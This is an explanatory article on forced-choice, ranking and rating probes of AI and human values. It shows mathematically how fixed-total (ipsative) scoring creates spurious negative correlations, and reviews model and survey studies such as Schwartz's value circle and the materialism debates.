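# Forced-choice and ranking probes of AI values, and the trade-offs they can create

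## What the probes ask, and three meanings of "trade-off"

A large language model, the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often has to favour one good thing over another in its answers, such as candour over tact or safety over freedom. To find out which values a model favours, researchers mostly use questionnaires, a method borrowed from psychology. The questions come in three kinds. A *rating probe* asks the model to score one value or statement on its own, for example from 1 to 6. A *forced-choice probe* asks it to pick one of two or more options and doesn't allow ties. A *ranking probe* asks it to put a whole list of values or statements in order.

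In a choice or a ranking, one value can rise only if another falls, so the scores can show a conflict that separate ratings would not. Researchers often read the answers as evidence that two values conflict, but the apparent conflict may come from the probe rather than the model. Findings differ even on the direction in which forced choice shifts the answers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites one study in which models' choices become more random after a correction for the order and labels of the options, another in which cultural effects grow stronger once researchers drop the closed options, and a third that found answers fairly consistent across formats.

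Here, saying that a model "holds a value" means only that its answers show a stable pattern across different ways of asking. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) similarly write of "systematic response patterns" in their review of the field, *Large language model psychometrics*, and make no claim about an underlying psychological state. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) reports that findings are still mixed on whether models keep a consistent set of values, so even this modest standard may be hard to meet.

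### Honesty and kindness, asked three ways

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a model values honesty and kindness. With a rating probe, she asks it to rate the importance of honesty from 1 to 6, then asks the same about kindness. The model could give both a 6 or both a 2, because the first rating doesn't limit the second.

Real questionnaires are less direct. Many studies use the revised Portrait Value Questionnaire, which has 57 short descriptions of a person, such as someone who finds it important to take care of those close to them. The respondent scores each description from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"), and the researcher averages the scores for the three descriptions that belong to each value.

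In a forced-choice probe, she describes a friend who has baked a bad cake and offers the model two options: (A) tell the friend the truth, or (B) spare the friend's feelings. The model returns a letter, which she records as a win for one value and a loss for the other. She records the same result whether the model leaned slightly or heavily towards A. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses minimal wording. It gives two descriptions of the state of the world, asks "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and instructs the model to reply with only "A" or "B". Models that reason before answering may do so, but they must still end with a letter. The wins are then combined into a rate over many dilemmas. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), for example, counts how often a model prefers one value to another among the everyday dilemmas in which both occur.

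A ranking probe needs more than two values, since ranking two values is the same as a forced choice. The researcher might add fairness and ambition, and the model might return fairness, honesty, kindness, ambition. Every respondent uses each position from 1 to 4 exactly once, so one that cares intensely about all four values and one that cares little about any of them can give identical lists. A ranking therefore doesn't show how much a respondent cares about the values overall, and people do differ in this. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorts respondents to the World Values Survey, a large international poll, into five types, and 24.4% of them fall into a type whose scores are subdued on all ten values in the analysis.

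If a model rates each value separately, it can give honesty the same top score as helpfulness or kindness, and the researcher then learns nothing about what it does when it cannot serve both. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that it is hard to infer priorities without setting good values against each other, but that binary choices introduce artefacts of their own and make the answers very sensitive to framing. It therefore keeps the conflict in the question but allows more than two answers.

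### Three claims that go by the name "trade-off"

The mildest claim is that the model has a *priority*, meaning that it puts one value first when two conflict. Psychologists make the same claim about people. Schwartz (2022) holds that everyone's values form an order of importance and that the trade-off among competing values guides what people do. He adds that people do pursue competing values, "but not in a single act"; they do so through different acts at different times. So a priority concerns only what happens when the values conflict, and it does not imply that holding one weakens the other. A model that tells the truth about the cake may be as kind as any other when it can be kind without being dishonest.

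An *exchange rate* is a stronger claim, about how much of one good the model gives up for a given amount of another. To estimate it a researcher needs quantities, or at least options that mix the two goods in different proportions. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, did this with the cake. They gave models short scenes in which a speaker has tasted somebody's cake (or read the poem, or watched the presentation) and privately thinks it deserves between one and five stars. The model chose what the speaker would say from eight options, four descriptive words and their negations, in random order. The researchers then fitted a formula, developed earlier for human speakers, that scores each possible utterance as a weighted sum:

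$$U_{\text{total}} = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}$$

The informational term $U_{\text{inf}}$ is the log-probability that a listener works out the true number of stars. The social term $U_{\text{soc}}$ is the number of stars the listener expects after hearing the utterance, so it rises with flattery. The last term covers the speaker's wish to *look* as if they were striking a certain balance between truth and kindness. The speaker is more likely to choose an utterance with a higher total. With the last term held constant, the ratio $\omega_{\text{soc}}/\omega_{\text{inf}}$ is an exchange rate, so a speaker with a ratio of 2 gives up two units of informativeness for one unit of good feeling. These units are specific to the formula, so the ratio is useful mainly for comparing speakers.

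People whose goal was to be both informative and kind tended to use indirect phrases, such as calling a one-star cake "not amazing", which conveys some of the truth and is still somewhat kind. A two-option probe would have missed these answers. Among the models, which date from around early 2025, the versions that reasoned before answering put more weight on information than on social utility. Instructing models to be informative or kind shifted the weights in the expected direction, and by more than the same goals shift people's. An exchange rate measured under one instruction therefore may not hold under another.

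The third claim is that two values are *negatively correlated*, meaning that respondents that score high on one tend to score low on the other. A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that summarises how two scores vary together over a set of respondents. It is positive if high scores on one tend to go with high scores on the other, and near zero if the two scores have no straight-line relation.

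A *respondent* is whatever supplies one row of scores, and a correlation needs many rows. A single ranking from one model is one row. If it places honesty above kindness, that is evidence for a priority, at least on that occasion, but not for a negative correlation. It also can't give an exchange rate, because a ranking contains no amounts. Even with many respondents, a shared priority doesn't determine the correlation. For example, if three respondents rate honesty and kindness 6 and 5, 4 and 3, and 2 and 1, all three put honesty first, yet the correlation between the two values is +1.

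### Schwartz's ten values and their circle

Many studies of models use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of human values from *Basic Human Values*. He defines each value by the goal it expresses. The values are listed below in their order around a circle, so the last is next to the first.

| Value | Goal |
|---|---|
| Power | status, control over people and resources |
| Achievement | personal success by social standards |
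| Hedonism | pleasure |
| Stimulation | excitement, novelty, challenge |
| Self-direction | independent thought and action |
| Universalism | tolerance and protection of all people and of nature |
| Benevolence | the welfare of people one is close to |
| Tradition | respect for inherited customs and ideas |
| Conformity | restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms |
| Security | safety and stability of society, relationships and self |

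Neighbouring values on the circle share a motive, and values on opposite sides have conflicting motives. Striving for success is likely to strengthen a person's social position, so achievement is compatible with power. It also tends to get in the way of helping others, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Two axes summarise the circle. One runs from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence), and the other from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity, tradition). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from 67 nations.

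Most people who rate one value highly rate the others highly too. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, examined six samples and found that 76% to 100% of the pairs of values correlated positively. In the largest sample, 54,673 adults in 29 European countries, 98% of pairs did, and the lowest correlation was −0.04. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, describe opposed values on the circle as correlating negatively and neighbours as correlating positively, but this is mostly untrue of people's ratings as they actually give them.

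Borg and Bardi also recovered the circle from the raw ratings, because two values are placed far apart when they correlate less than other pairs do, whether the correlation is positive or negative. Strong negative correlations appear in measures of relative importance, which researchers usually calculate by subtracting each person's average rating from their ratings. This gives every respondent's scores the same total, which by itself guarantees some negative correlation.

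### Who supplies the rows

In a survey of people, each person is one respondent and takes up one row of the data. When the subjects are models, the researcher has to decide what counts as a respondent, and the options are not interchangeable.

She can run the same model many times. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) does this with independent runs and no memory between them, to see how reproducible the answers are. Repetition is a good way to check for noise, but it often reveals little about correlations because the runs may hardly differ. In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave the 57-item questionnaire to six models 300 times under each of five prompts. With the questionnaire alone, the runs either showed negligible variation or contradicted themselves on items about the same value. With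 the randomness setting at zero, Gemma 2 27B gave some values the same score in every run, so those scores could not be correlated with anything.

A researcher can also have one model play many characters. Rozen and colleagues tried names, demographic profiles, invented biographies and "value anchors", which tell the model to answer as a person who cares about, for instance, "obeying all rules and laws". The anchors worked best. On a measure of misfit between a model's map of the values and the human one, where zero is a perfect match, Gemini Pro went from 0.87 with the bare questionnaire to 0.11 with anchors. It improved because the model gave the anchored value the highest score, its neighbours on the circle similar scores, and the values across the circle low ones. This is decent evidence that the model can portray people whose values fit together as human values do. It is much weaker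 evidence about how the model answers without an assigned character, and Rozen and colleagues conclude that one cannot treat these models as individuals with coherent priorities.

Varying the prompt raises a further problem. As Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Unsampled Truth*, the prompt, together with the model's weights, is both the measuring instrument and the respondent. They gave two personality questionnaires to 13 open models, crossing five personas with five equivalent versions each of the persona text, the task instruction, the item and the answer symbols (1 to 5, a to e and so on). Switching between equivalent versions moved the answers by roughly half a step to a full step on a five-point scale, and for a substantial share of the items it explained more of the variation than the persona did. Differences across a "population" of prompts may therefore partly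 reflect reactions to answer symbols. The models had at most 14 billion parameters and ran without reasoning, so the size of the effect in larger models is an open question.

Finally, she can compare different models, or pool models and prompts. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) paired 33 models with 21 prompts to create 693 respondents, and derived a structure of values from the whole pool. A correlation across models need not hold within any of them. Here is an invented case with two models and three personas.

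| Model | Persona | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | blunt critic | 6 | 4 |
| A | neutral colleague | 5 | 5 |
| A | gentle friend | 4 | 6 |
| B | blunt critic | 3 | 1 |
| B | neutral colleague | 2 | 2 |
| B | gentle friend | 1 | 3 |

Within each model the correlation is −1, so each extra point of honesty comes with one less point of kindness. Over all six rows it is about +0.54, because model A scores everything higher than model B does. The reverse can happen just as easily. The more honest models can be the less kind ones even though no single model gives up either trait when its persona changes. Showing that honesty and kindness conflict *in a model* requires rows from that model.

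## Why a fixed total produces negative correlations

Even with many rows from a single model, correlations can mislead if every row adds up to the same total. Rankings of four items, for example, always add up to 10 (1 + 2 + 3 + 4). Psychologists call such scores *ipsative*. According to *Ipsative Data* (Abdi, 2022), Raymond Cattell coined the word in 1944, from the Latin for "self", to describe measurements that are meaningful only relative to the person who gave them. *Normative* scores, by contrast, have levels that researchers can compare between respondents.

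Separate ratings get a fixed total when researchers subtract each respondent's average from their ratings, or convert the ratings to ranks or to shares of the respondent's total. This turns the respondent's *raw scores* into *normalised scores*, which are ipsative.

### From a fixed total to a negative average

The proof uses the *covariance* of two scores, which is positive when they tend to be above or below their averages together, and negative when one tends to be above its average while the other is below. A score's covariance with itself is its variance. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which are the square roots of the variances.

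Let $x_1, \dots, x_k$ be the scores on $k$ values, and suppose they add up to the same number for every respondent. A number that never changes has zero covariance with everything, so for any value $i$

$$0 = \operatorname{Cov}(x_i,\; x_1 + \dots + x_k) = \operatorname{Var}(x_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} \operatorname{Cov}(x_i, x_j).$$

Because the total score is fixed, each row of the covariance matrix, the table of covariances between every pair of values, sums to zero. One entry in each row is a value's covariance with itself, which is its variance. If the value's score varies at all, this entry is positive, so the other entries must add up to a negative number of the same size. The value therefore has a negative covariance with at least one other value.

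If all the scores have the same variance, dividing the equation by that variance turns the covariances into correlations. The $k-1$ correlations in each row then add up to −1, so their average, the *constant-sum baseline*, is $-1/(k-1)$.

| Values ($k$) | Average correlation | Pairs of values | Pairs free to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.11 | 45 | 35 |
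| 16 | −0.07 | 120 | 104 |

The last column shows how many correlations can still vary when every row must add up to −1. With two or three equally variable values, none can. If respondents rank three such values, every pair will have a correlation of −0.5, whatever the respondents think. If the variances differ, the three correlations can differ, but they are still determined by the variances, because $\operatorname{Cov}(x_1,x_2) = \tfrac12\left(\operatorname{Var}(x_3) - \operatorname{Var}(x_1) - \operatorname{Var}(x_2)\right)$. With ten or sixteen values, single pairs can correlate positively or strongly negatively, and only the average has to match the baseline.

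*How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2012) gives the same formula for personality tests that make people rank statements about themselves. It adds that the scores on any one trait can be calculated exactly from the scores on the rest, which rules out some standard methods of finding the dimensions behind a set of scores. Other methods still run but tend to return dimensions that set traits against each other even when the traits are not opposed in normative data.

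### Three models and three values

Suppose three models rate honesty, kindness and fairness from 1 to 10. In the last column of the table, a model's top value gets 3 points and its bottom value gets 1.

| Model | Raw ratings (honesty, kindness, fairness) | Mean | Ratings minus the mean | Rank points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 3, 2 | 3 | +1, 0, −1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| B | 5, 7, 6 | 6 | −1, +1, 0 | 1, 3, 2 |
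| C | 9, 8, 10 | 9 | 0, −1, +1 | 2, 1, 3 |

In the raw ratings, honesty and kindness correlate at +0.79, and fairness correlates with each of them at +0.94. The correlations are high because model C scores everything high and model A scores everything low. After the researcher subtracts each model's mean, all three correlations are −0.5. The rank points are these adjusted scores with 2 added to each, so their correlations are also −0.5.

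The raw correlations can be misleading too. Model C may hold all three values more strongly, or it may only tend to use the top of the scale, in which case +0.94 is too high. The −0.5 would appear either way, so it isn't evidence that any of these values conflict. Working out what the raw level means requires comparing raw and fixed-total scores on real data.

With more values, normalising has less uniform effects. Abdi gives a small table in which six raters score five items, labelled A to E. One rater gives everything 18 to 20 and another gives everything 3 to 5. In the raw scores, all five items rise and fall together, and raters differ mainly in how high they score overall. When Abdi subtracts each rater's mean and evens out the spreads, the main difference is between two raters who favour A and D and four who favour B, C and E. Subtracting the means alone changes the correlation between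 A and B from +0.79 to −0.73. Items B and E, which get identical scores from every rater, correlate at +1 before and after the subtraction.

The baseline for five items is −0.25, so the −0.73 partly reflects these raters' disagreement about which item is better. One puts B five points above A, and another puts A five points above B. Even so, raters who score A high mostly score B high too.

### What rankings cannot reveal

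Subtracting a model's mean score from each of its scores leaves the differences between its values unchanged. If Model A rates honesty two points above fairness, its normalised scores for the two are still two points apart. Ranks keep the order but not the size of the gaps. Since both methods preserve the order, a fixed total doesn't undermine claims about which values a model prioritises over others.

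The overall level is lost. If model A added 3 to all its ratings, its normalised scores and its ranks would stay the same. This holds even if every respondent adds a different amount, and those amounts can change the raw correlations completely. Suppose respondent $r$ raises all its ratings by $g_r$. The covariance between values $i$ and $j$ then grows by $a_i + a_j$, where $a_i = \operatorname{Cov}(x_i, g) + \tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}(g)$. Write $S$ for the raw covariance matrix, $\mathbf{1}$ for a column of $k$ ones and $a$ for the column of the $a_i$. The new covariance matrix is

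$$S + a\mathbf{1}' + \mathbf{1}a'.$$

The prime turns a column into a row. Now write $C$ for the operation that subtracts each respondent's mean. The covariance matrix of the normalised scores is $CSC$. A column of ones has no differences within it, so $C$ turns it into zeros, and both extra terms vanish:

$$C\,(S + a\mathbf{1}' + \mathbf{1}a')\,C = CSC.$$

The two raw structures look identical after $C$ is applied. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), which studies chatbot rankings based on people's pairwise votes, also proves the converse. If two covariance matrices give every difference between scores the same variance, they can differ only by a term of this form. Such data therefore contain only the variation in the differences.

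When three equally variable values are uncorrelated, each pair of their normalised scores correlates at −0.5. The result is the same when the values all correlate at +0.9, when they all correlate at −0.4, and for any other common correlation from −0.5 to just below +1.

Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, gives a less uniform pair of matrices. In the first, three items are equally variable and uncorrelated. In the second, the variances are 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25, and two of the three pairs of items correlate positively, at about 0.12 and 0.27. Under the usual model, in which each item's appeal is normally distributed, no number of pairwise choices could tell the two matrices apart. Cattelan adds that recovering the missing level takes more experiments or assumptions. Some newer scoring models rely on such assumptions.

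The fixed total also affects comparisons with measures outside the questionnaire. As Brown and Maydeu-Olivares note, the covariances of ipsative scores with any outside measure add up to zero. Suppose a researcher compares the value rankings of many models with how often each model lies in a separate test. If models that rank some values higher tend to lie less, models that rank certain other values higher must tend to lie more. This would happen even if caring more about each value, considered separately, went with less lying.

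### Win counts, Elo ratings and utilities

Many scores in studies of AI values have a fixed total even though they don't look like rankings. Every forced choice produces one win. If each of 16 values is paired once with every other, there are 120 contests and so 120 wins, however much the model cares about any of the values. The win rates average 50%, and the values' shares of the wins add up to 100%. If some values appear in more dilemmas than others, the average is still 50% once the researcher weights each value's win rate by its number of contests.

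Personality tests have traditionally worked in the same way. In an example from Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, people see four statements, including "I manage to relax easily" and "I am careful over detail", and mark the one most like them and the one least like them. The statement marked "most" adds 2 points to its trait's score, the one marked "least" adds 0, and the other two add 1 each. Every block of statements therefore adds 4 points in total.

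Elo ratings, which come from chess, have a fixed total because the winner of each contest gains exactly the points the loser loses. The winner gains more if the win was unexpected. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate Elo ratings for 16 values from models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas, then rank the values from 1 to 16, so the ranks add up to 136 for every model.

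This limits what one can conclude when models rank values differently. Care is among the top three values for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, but 10th for GPT-4.1 and 11th for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Care loses to more values in the last two models, but they might still value it as much as Gemini does if they hold all 16 values more strongly.

Chiu and colleagues also compare how 16 values rank in situations that affect humans and in situations that affect other AI systems, averaged over 10 models. When humans are affected, justice ranks 6.9 places higher and privacy 5.9 higher, while communication ranks 6.3 places lower and truthfulness 3.8 lower. Both lists use the same 16 ranks, so the differences must add up to zero. Truthfulness could fall almost four places because justice, privacy and a few other values moved past it, even if the models were no more willing to deceive people.

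Utilities raise the same problem in a less visible form. The two standard models for pairwise choices, Bradley–Terry and Thurstone, give each option a number and make the probability of choosing one option over another depend on the difference between their numbers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fit a Thurstone model to the choices that AI models make between 500 possible states of the world:

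$$\Pr(\text{choose } x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu_x - \mu_y, \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}.$$

Here $\mu$ is an outcome's average utility and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of that utility from one occasion to the next. So $d$ is the gap between the two averages, and $s$ is the typical size of the random variation in that gap. The function $\Phi$ converts $d/s$ into a probability. Adding 100 to every $\mu$ leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a model that rates all 500 outcomes as good and a model that rates them all as bad get the same utilities if the gaps between outcomes are the same.

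Anyone fitting such a model must therefore choose a zero point. Cattelan lists two common conventions: the utilities add up to zero, or one option serves as the reference and has a utility of zero. The convention doesn't affect the predicted choices, but it can reverse the sign of a correlation. Suppose again that three values are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the researcher knows everything about each respondent's utilities except the zero point. If each respondent's utilities add up to zero, honesty and kindness correlate at −0.5. If fairness is the reference, they correlate at +0.5, because each respondent's fairness utility is subtracted from both.

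### Partly ipsative designs and longer lists

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares distinguish fully ipsative scores from *partly ipsative* ones, which behave more like normative scores. In a partly ipsative design, the total can vary somewhat. For example, a block of statements may include a filler that belongs to none of the values under study, so a respondent who often picks the filler gets a lower total. Letting a model reject both options, with no points for either value, has a similar effect. Allowing a tie worth half a point to each value leaves the total fixed, because the two values still receive one point between them.

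The benefit depends on how much the total varies. If $k$ scores each have variance $\sigma^2$ and their total has variance $V$, their average correlation is

$$\bar r = \frac{V/(k\sigma^2) - 1}{k - 1}.$$

When the total is fixed, its variance $V$ is 0 and the average correlation equals the baseline. When the scores are uncorrelated, $V = k\sigma^2$ and the average correlation is zero. If the total of ten values has half the variance it would have for uncorrelated scores, the average correlation is about −0.06 instead of −0.11. Leaving one value out of the analysis doesn't help, because the correlations among the remaining scores stay the same even though their total now varies.

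Longer lists bring the baseline closer to zero, since many small falls can offset a rise in one value. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares put the average correlation at about −0.03 for 30 scales, which leaves room for a wide range of positive and negative correlations. They also report the psychologist Helen Baron's argument that with many fairly unrelated traits, few people are high or low on all of them, so removing each person's average distorts few profiles. They still conclude that longer lists reduce the problem but don't solve it.

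Baron's condition is doubtful for values, because most pairs of values in Borg and Bardi's samples correlated positively. If 30 equally variable values all correlate at +0.6 in the raw ratings, their normalised scores will correlate at −0.03. Although this baseline is close to zero, a researcher who takes it as the correlation between the values will be off by 0.63.

### A ranking probe with 140 statements

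Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, asked people and models to order 140 moral statements by how far each is "worth prioritizing" as a general moral principle. They used a *Q-sort*, an established psychological method in which respondents place statements in columns that each have a set number of places:

| Column | +4 | +3 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
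| Statements | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 28 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

The researchers recruited 35 people through personal networks to do the sorting on a computer. The participants lived in 22 countries, 31 participants were under 35, and the median time was 44 minutes. Twelve models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families returned all 140 statement numbers in order of priority. A program then put the first eight in column +4, the next twelve in column +3, and so on. Each model did this ten times at a randomness setting of 0 and ten times at 0.7, for a total of 240 model sorts. The column values in every sort, human or model, add up to zero.

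The researchers first correlated people's sorts with one another and found three shared viewpoints, which they called Empathic Protection (22 people), Civic Decency (8) and Liberty & Accountability (5). Leaving out one person at a time barely changed the result. The quotas don't distort this step, because a correlation between two people's sorts ignores each person's average.

Each of the three viewpoints has its own typical sort, so every statement has three scores that serve as its coordinates on a map. Zheng and colleagues drew a similar map for the models from the differences between the ten runs at each setting. To compare the maps, they rotated the human map to fit the model's as closely as possible and correlated the coordinates. They also checked whether statements that were close together on one map were close together on the other. Both measures equal 1 for a perfect match and are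 near 0 if the maps have nothing in common.

The matches were weak. With randomness at 0, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 scored highest on the first measure, at 0.37, and DeepSeek-V3 scored highest on the second, at 0.18. Using the full order of the statements instead of the nine columns gave similar results. A model's consistency across runs did not predict its similarity. Gemini-2.5-Pro's runs correlated with one another at 0.997, but it scored 0.07 on the first measure, while GPT-5.1's runs correlated at only 0.47. The two smaller Qwen3 models gave the same order in all ten runs, so their runs had no differences to map.

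The human map reflects disagreement between 35 people, while a model's map reflects how its answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. A poor match between them is therefore weak evidence that the model organises its values differently from people. A simpler comparison avoids this problem by correlating a model's average order with the human viewpoint it resembles most. These correlations had a median of 0.14 and a maximum of 0.33, so the models' priorities did differ from those of this group of people. But the priorities also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When the researchers reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1, the average orders for different wordings correlated at only 0.10 with randomness set to 0 and 0.30 with it set to 0.7, though each wording had just three runs.

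The quotas also make it hard to tell from a score how acceptable a respondent finds a statement. The instructions define column −4 as "extremely unacceptable" and ask respondents to reserve it for the most harmful principles. Yet everyone has to put eight statements there, and 56 in the negative columns altogether, even though most of the statements are ones that few people would reject. In the typical sort for Empathic Protection, column −4 contains "Protecting civil liberties is a core moral task of any just society". People who stress empathy probably put it there because they liked other statements better and had to fill the column, not because they find civil liberties unacceptable.

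With 140 statements, the constant-sum baseline is negligible. If respondents placed the statements at random, any two would correlate at −1/139, or about −0.007. But the baseline becomes larger when researchers score each value by adding up or averaging its statements. If the 140 statements form ten groups of 14, the ten group totals still add up to zero for every respondent, so the derivation applies with $k = 10$ and the average correlation is −0.11.

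The effect returns because the tiny covariances add up. Two groups of 14 statements form 14 × 14 = 196 pairs with one statement from each group. If each statement's score has variance $\sigma^2$, the covariance between the two group totals is $-196\sigma^2/139$, or about $-1.41\sigma^2$. Each total has a variance of about $12.69\sigma^2$, so the correlation between them is about −0.11. The baseline correlation therefore depends on how many scores the researcher correlates, and a long list of items does not make it smaller once she has combined them into a few values.

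Unequal groups make matters worse for the largest ones. Zheng and colleagues do not correlate totals for different values, but their list shows what would happen. They label the statements with a finer version of Schwartz's list that has 19 values. Concern for the welfare of all people, a part of universalism, has 42 statements; caring for people one is close to, a part of benevolence, has 18; and stimulation has none. Under random placement, the totals of two groups with $m$ and $n$ statements correlate at

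$$-\sqrt{\frac{mn}{(140-m)(140-n)}}.$$

If every respondent sorted the statements at random, the expected correlation between groups of 42 and 18 statements would be −0.25. Universalism and benevolence, which are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, would therefore look like opposed values with these group sizes.

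## What happened when people ranked and rated the same values

If a fixed total can create negative correlations by itself, people who rank a list of values and people who rate it should agree on which values matter most but differ on which values conflict. Survey researchers have tested this prediction several times since the 1970s.

### What parents want in a child

Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, compared ranking and rating in the 1980 General Social Survey, a national poll of American adults. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a research report on the same experiment, gives the details. The survey randomly assigned people to a format and showed everyone the same 13 qualities a child might have. In the ranking group, 655 parents picked the three most desirable qualities, the most desirable of those three, the three least important, and the least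 important of all. In the rating group, 318 parents rated each quality separately, from "not at all important" to "extremely important".

The table shows the average scores for six of the qualities, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Quality | Ranking group | Rating group |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 3.12 | 3.64 |
| Good sense and judgement | 2.46 | 3.31 |
| Obedience | 2.38 | 3.30 |
| Responsibility | 2.35 | 3.29 |
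| Neatness and cleanliness | 1.48 | 2.93 |
| Acting as a child should | 0.84 | 2.71 |

The two groups put the 13 qualities in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The ratings were much closer together, and even the lowest average was not far below 3 ("very important").

The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations among many items. In the rankings, they found one dimension, with good judgement, responsibility and curiosity at one end and obedience, manners and cleanliness at the other, so self-direction looked like the opposite of conformity. In the ratings, all 13 qualities correlated positively. Self-direction and conformity were two separate dimensions with a correlation of +0.68, so parents who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly.

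The ranking analysis already allowed for the fixed total, and the opposition remained. But the model only makes the calculation possible; it can't recover the overall level that rankings leave out. It requires the loadings, which measure how strongly each quality goes with the dimension, to add up to zero, so any dimension it finds in rankings must have two ends. For example, if the self-direction qualities would load at 0.8 in ratings and an equal number of conformity qualities at 0.2, subtracting the average of 0.5 turns these into +0.3 and −0.3. The fixed total doesn't decide which qualities end up together, though, so the grouping of obedience, manners and cleanliness is a real finding about parents. The model also fitted the rankings poorly, scoring 0.66 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit.

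The researchers explain the ratings by suggesting that people use different parts of the scale, which pushes all the correlations up. To remove this effect, they took the difference between each parent's scores for self-direction and conformity, and tested how well education, occupation, income, race and religion predicted it. These characteristics explained 44% of the variation in this difference in the ranking group, but only 27% in the rating group. The researchers count this in favour of rankings. It does suggest that rankings measure the difference more precisely, but it can't show whether parents who rated everything highly were careless or really cared about all of it.

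In *A Test of the Form-Resistant Correlation Hypothesis*, Krosnick and Alwin (1988) looked for careless respondents among 466 adults from the same survey. They suspected that some people avoid hard choices by giving every quality the same high rating. When they removed these people, the rating results resembled the ranking results. Hino and Imai (2008), in *Ranking vs. Rating*, put the group at about 10% of respondents and object that some of them may have thought carefully and still rated everything equally. Removing people who rate every quality high or every quality low also reduces the correlations between ratings, whatever their reasons, because both kinds of respondent push those correlations up.

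### Materialist and postmaterialist goals

Political scientists argued longer over the same issue. In the 1970s Ronald Inglehart proposed that Western societies were moving from *materialist* goals, such as economic growth and public order, to *postmaterialist* ones, such as free speech and a greater say at work. The short version of his question, reproduced in GESIS's *Value Orientation (Inglehart Materialism/Postmaterialism Items)*, lists four goals for the country: maintaining order, giving people more say in government, fighting rising prices and protecting free speech. People pick the most important and then the second most important. Those who pick order and prices are classed as materialists, those who pick the other two as postmaterialists, and the rest as mixed.

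A longer version has twelve goals, six materialist and six postmaterialist. When Inglehart analysed rankings of these goals from the European Community in 1973, he found a single dimension running from materialist to postmaterialist goals. According to Hino and Imai, he conceded that factor analysis of rankings was "somewhat unconventional" but thought the bias minor with twelve items. The constant-sum baseline for twelve items is indeed only −0.09. But the theory is about two kinds of goals, and in a full ranking the totals for the two kinds correlate at exactly −1, however people rank the goals.

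Several researchers asked people to rate the goals instead. In the Dutch election study of 1981, Jan van Deth had people score all twelve from 1 to 7 and then rank them. He concluded that researchers should prefer ratings unless someone could deal with the fixed total that ranking imposes. Clive Bean and Elim Papadakis (1994) did much the same in Australia. In their ratings, all twelve goals pointed in the same direction on the main dimension. They also extracted two separate dimensions, one for each kind of goal, and argued that people can hold both. But their method forced these two dimensions to be uncorrelated, so it could provide evidence against a strict opposition between the two kinds of goals but could not show how they were related.

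Reimer (1988), in *No Values*, found separate materialist and postmaterialist dimensions in a 1986 Swedish postal survey that used a seven-point scale. He accepted that forcing people to choose might seem to reveal their true values, but argued that people seldom have to choose in daily life and usually reconcile their goals, meeting most of them at least partly.

Reimer's data also show that rankings can miss how much people care about each goal. In the four-goal question, young Swedes were more likely than older ones to count as postmaterialists. But when people rated the twelve goals separately, ratings for nine of them rose with age, including postmaterialist ones. A young person could therefore rank free speech above stable prices while caring less about both than an older person does. In the same survey, young people rated pleasure, love and an exciting life higher than older people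 did, so they weren't simply giving everything low ratings.

Inglehart (1994), in *Polarized Priorities or Flexible Alternatives?*, replied to Bean and Papadakis that he agreed with most of their analysis but not with their interpretation. In Hino and Imai's summary, he argued that surveys should make people choose because values are about priorities, and that ratings create or inflate positive correlations because some people answer the same way whatever the question. The first point has some force in politics, since a government with a limited budget has to put some goals ahead of others. But a voter who would fund the police before the arts may still want both more than her neighbour does, and a ranking would not show that difference.

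Critics also claimed that people's first and second choices on the four-goal index were randomly related. Inglehart and Abramson answered in *Measuring postmaterialism* (1999) that the critics had made unwarranted assumptions about how answers to ipsative questions should be related. Someone who has picked a materialist goal has one materialist and two postmaterialist goals left, so a random second pick would match the first only a third of the time. Reimer reports that about 25% of people in the 1985 Swedish election study were materialists and 15% were postmaterialists. About 40% therefore made matching picks, which is only slightly above chance.

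The Dutch and Australian respondents had rated the goals before ranking them, so their ratings may have influenced their rankings. Hino and Imai avoided this by randomly assigning Japanese adults to either rank or rate the goals after the 2007 upper-house election. They analysed 522 people who ranked the twelve goals and 811 who rated them on an eleven-point scale. Initially, as in earlier studies, the rankings gave one dimension with the two kinds of goals largely at opposite ends, while all twelve ratings pointed the same way.

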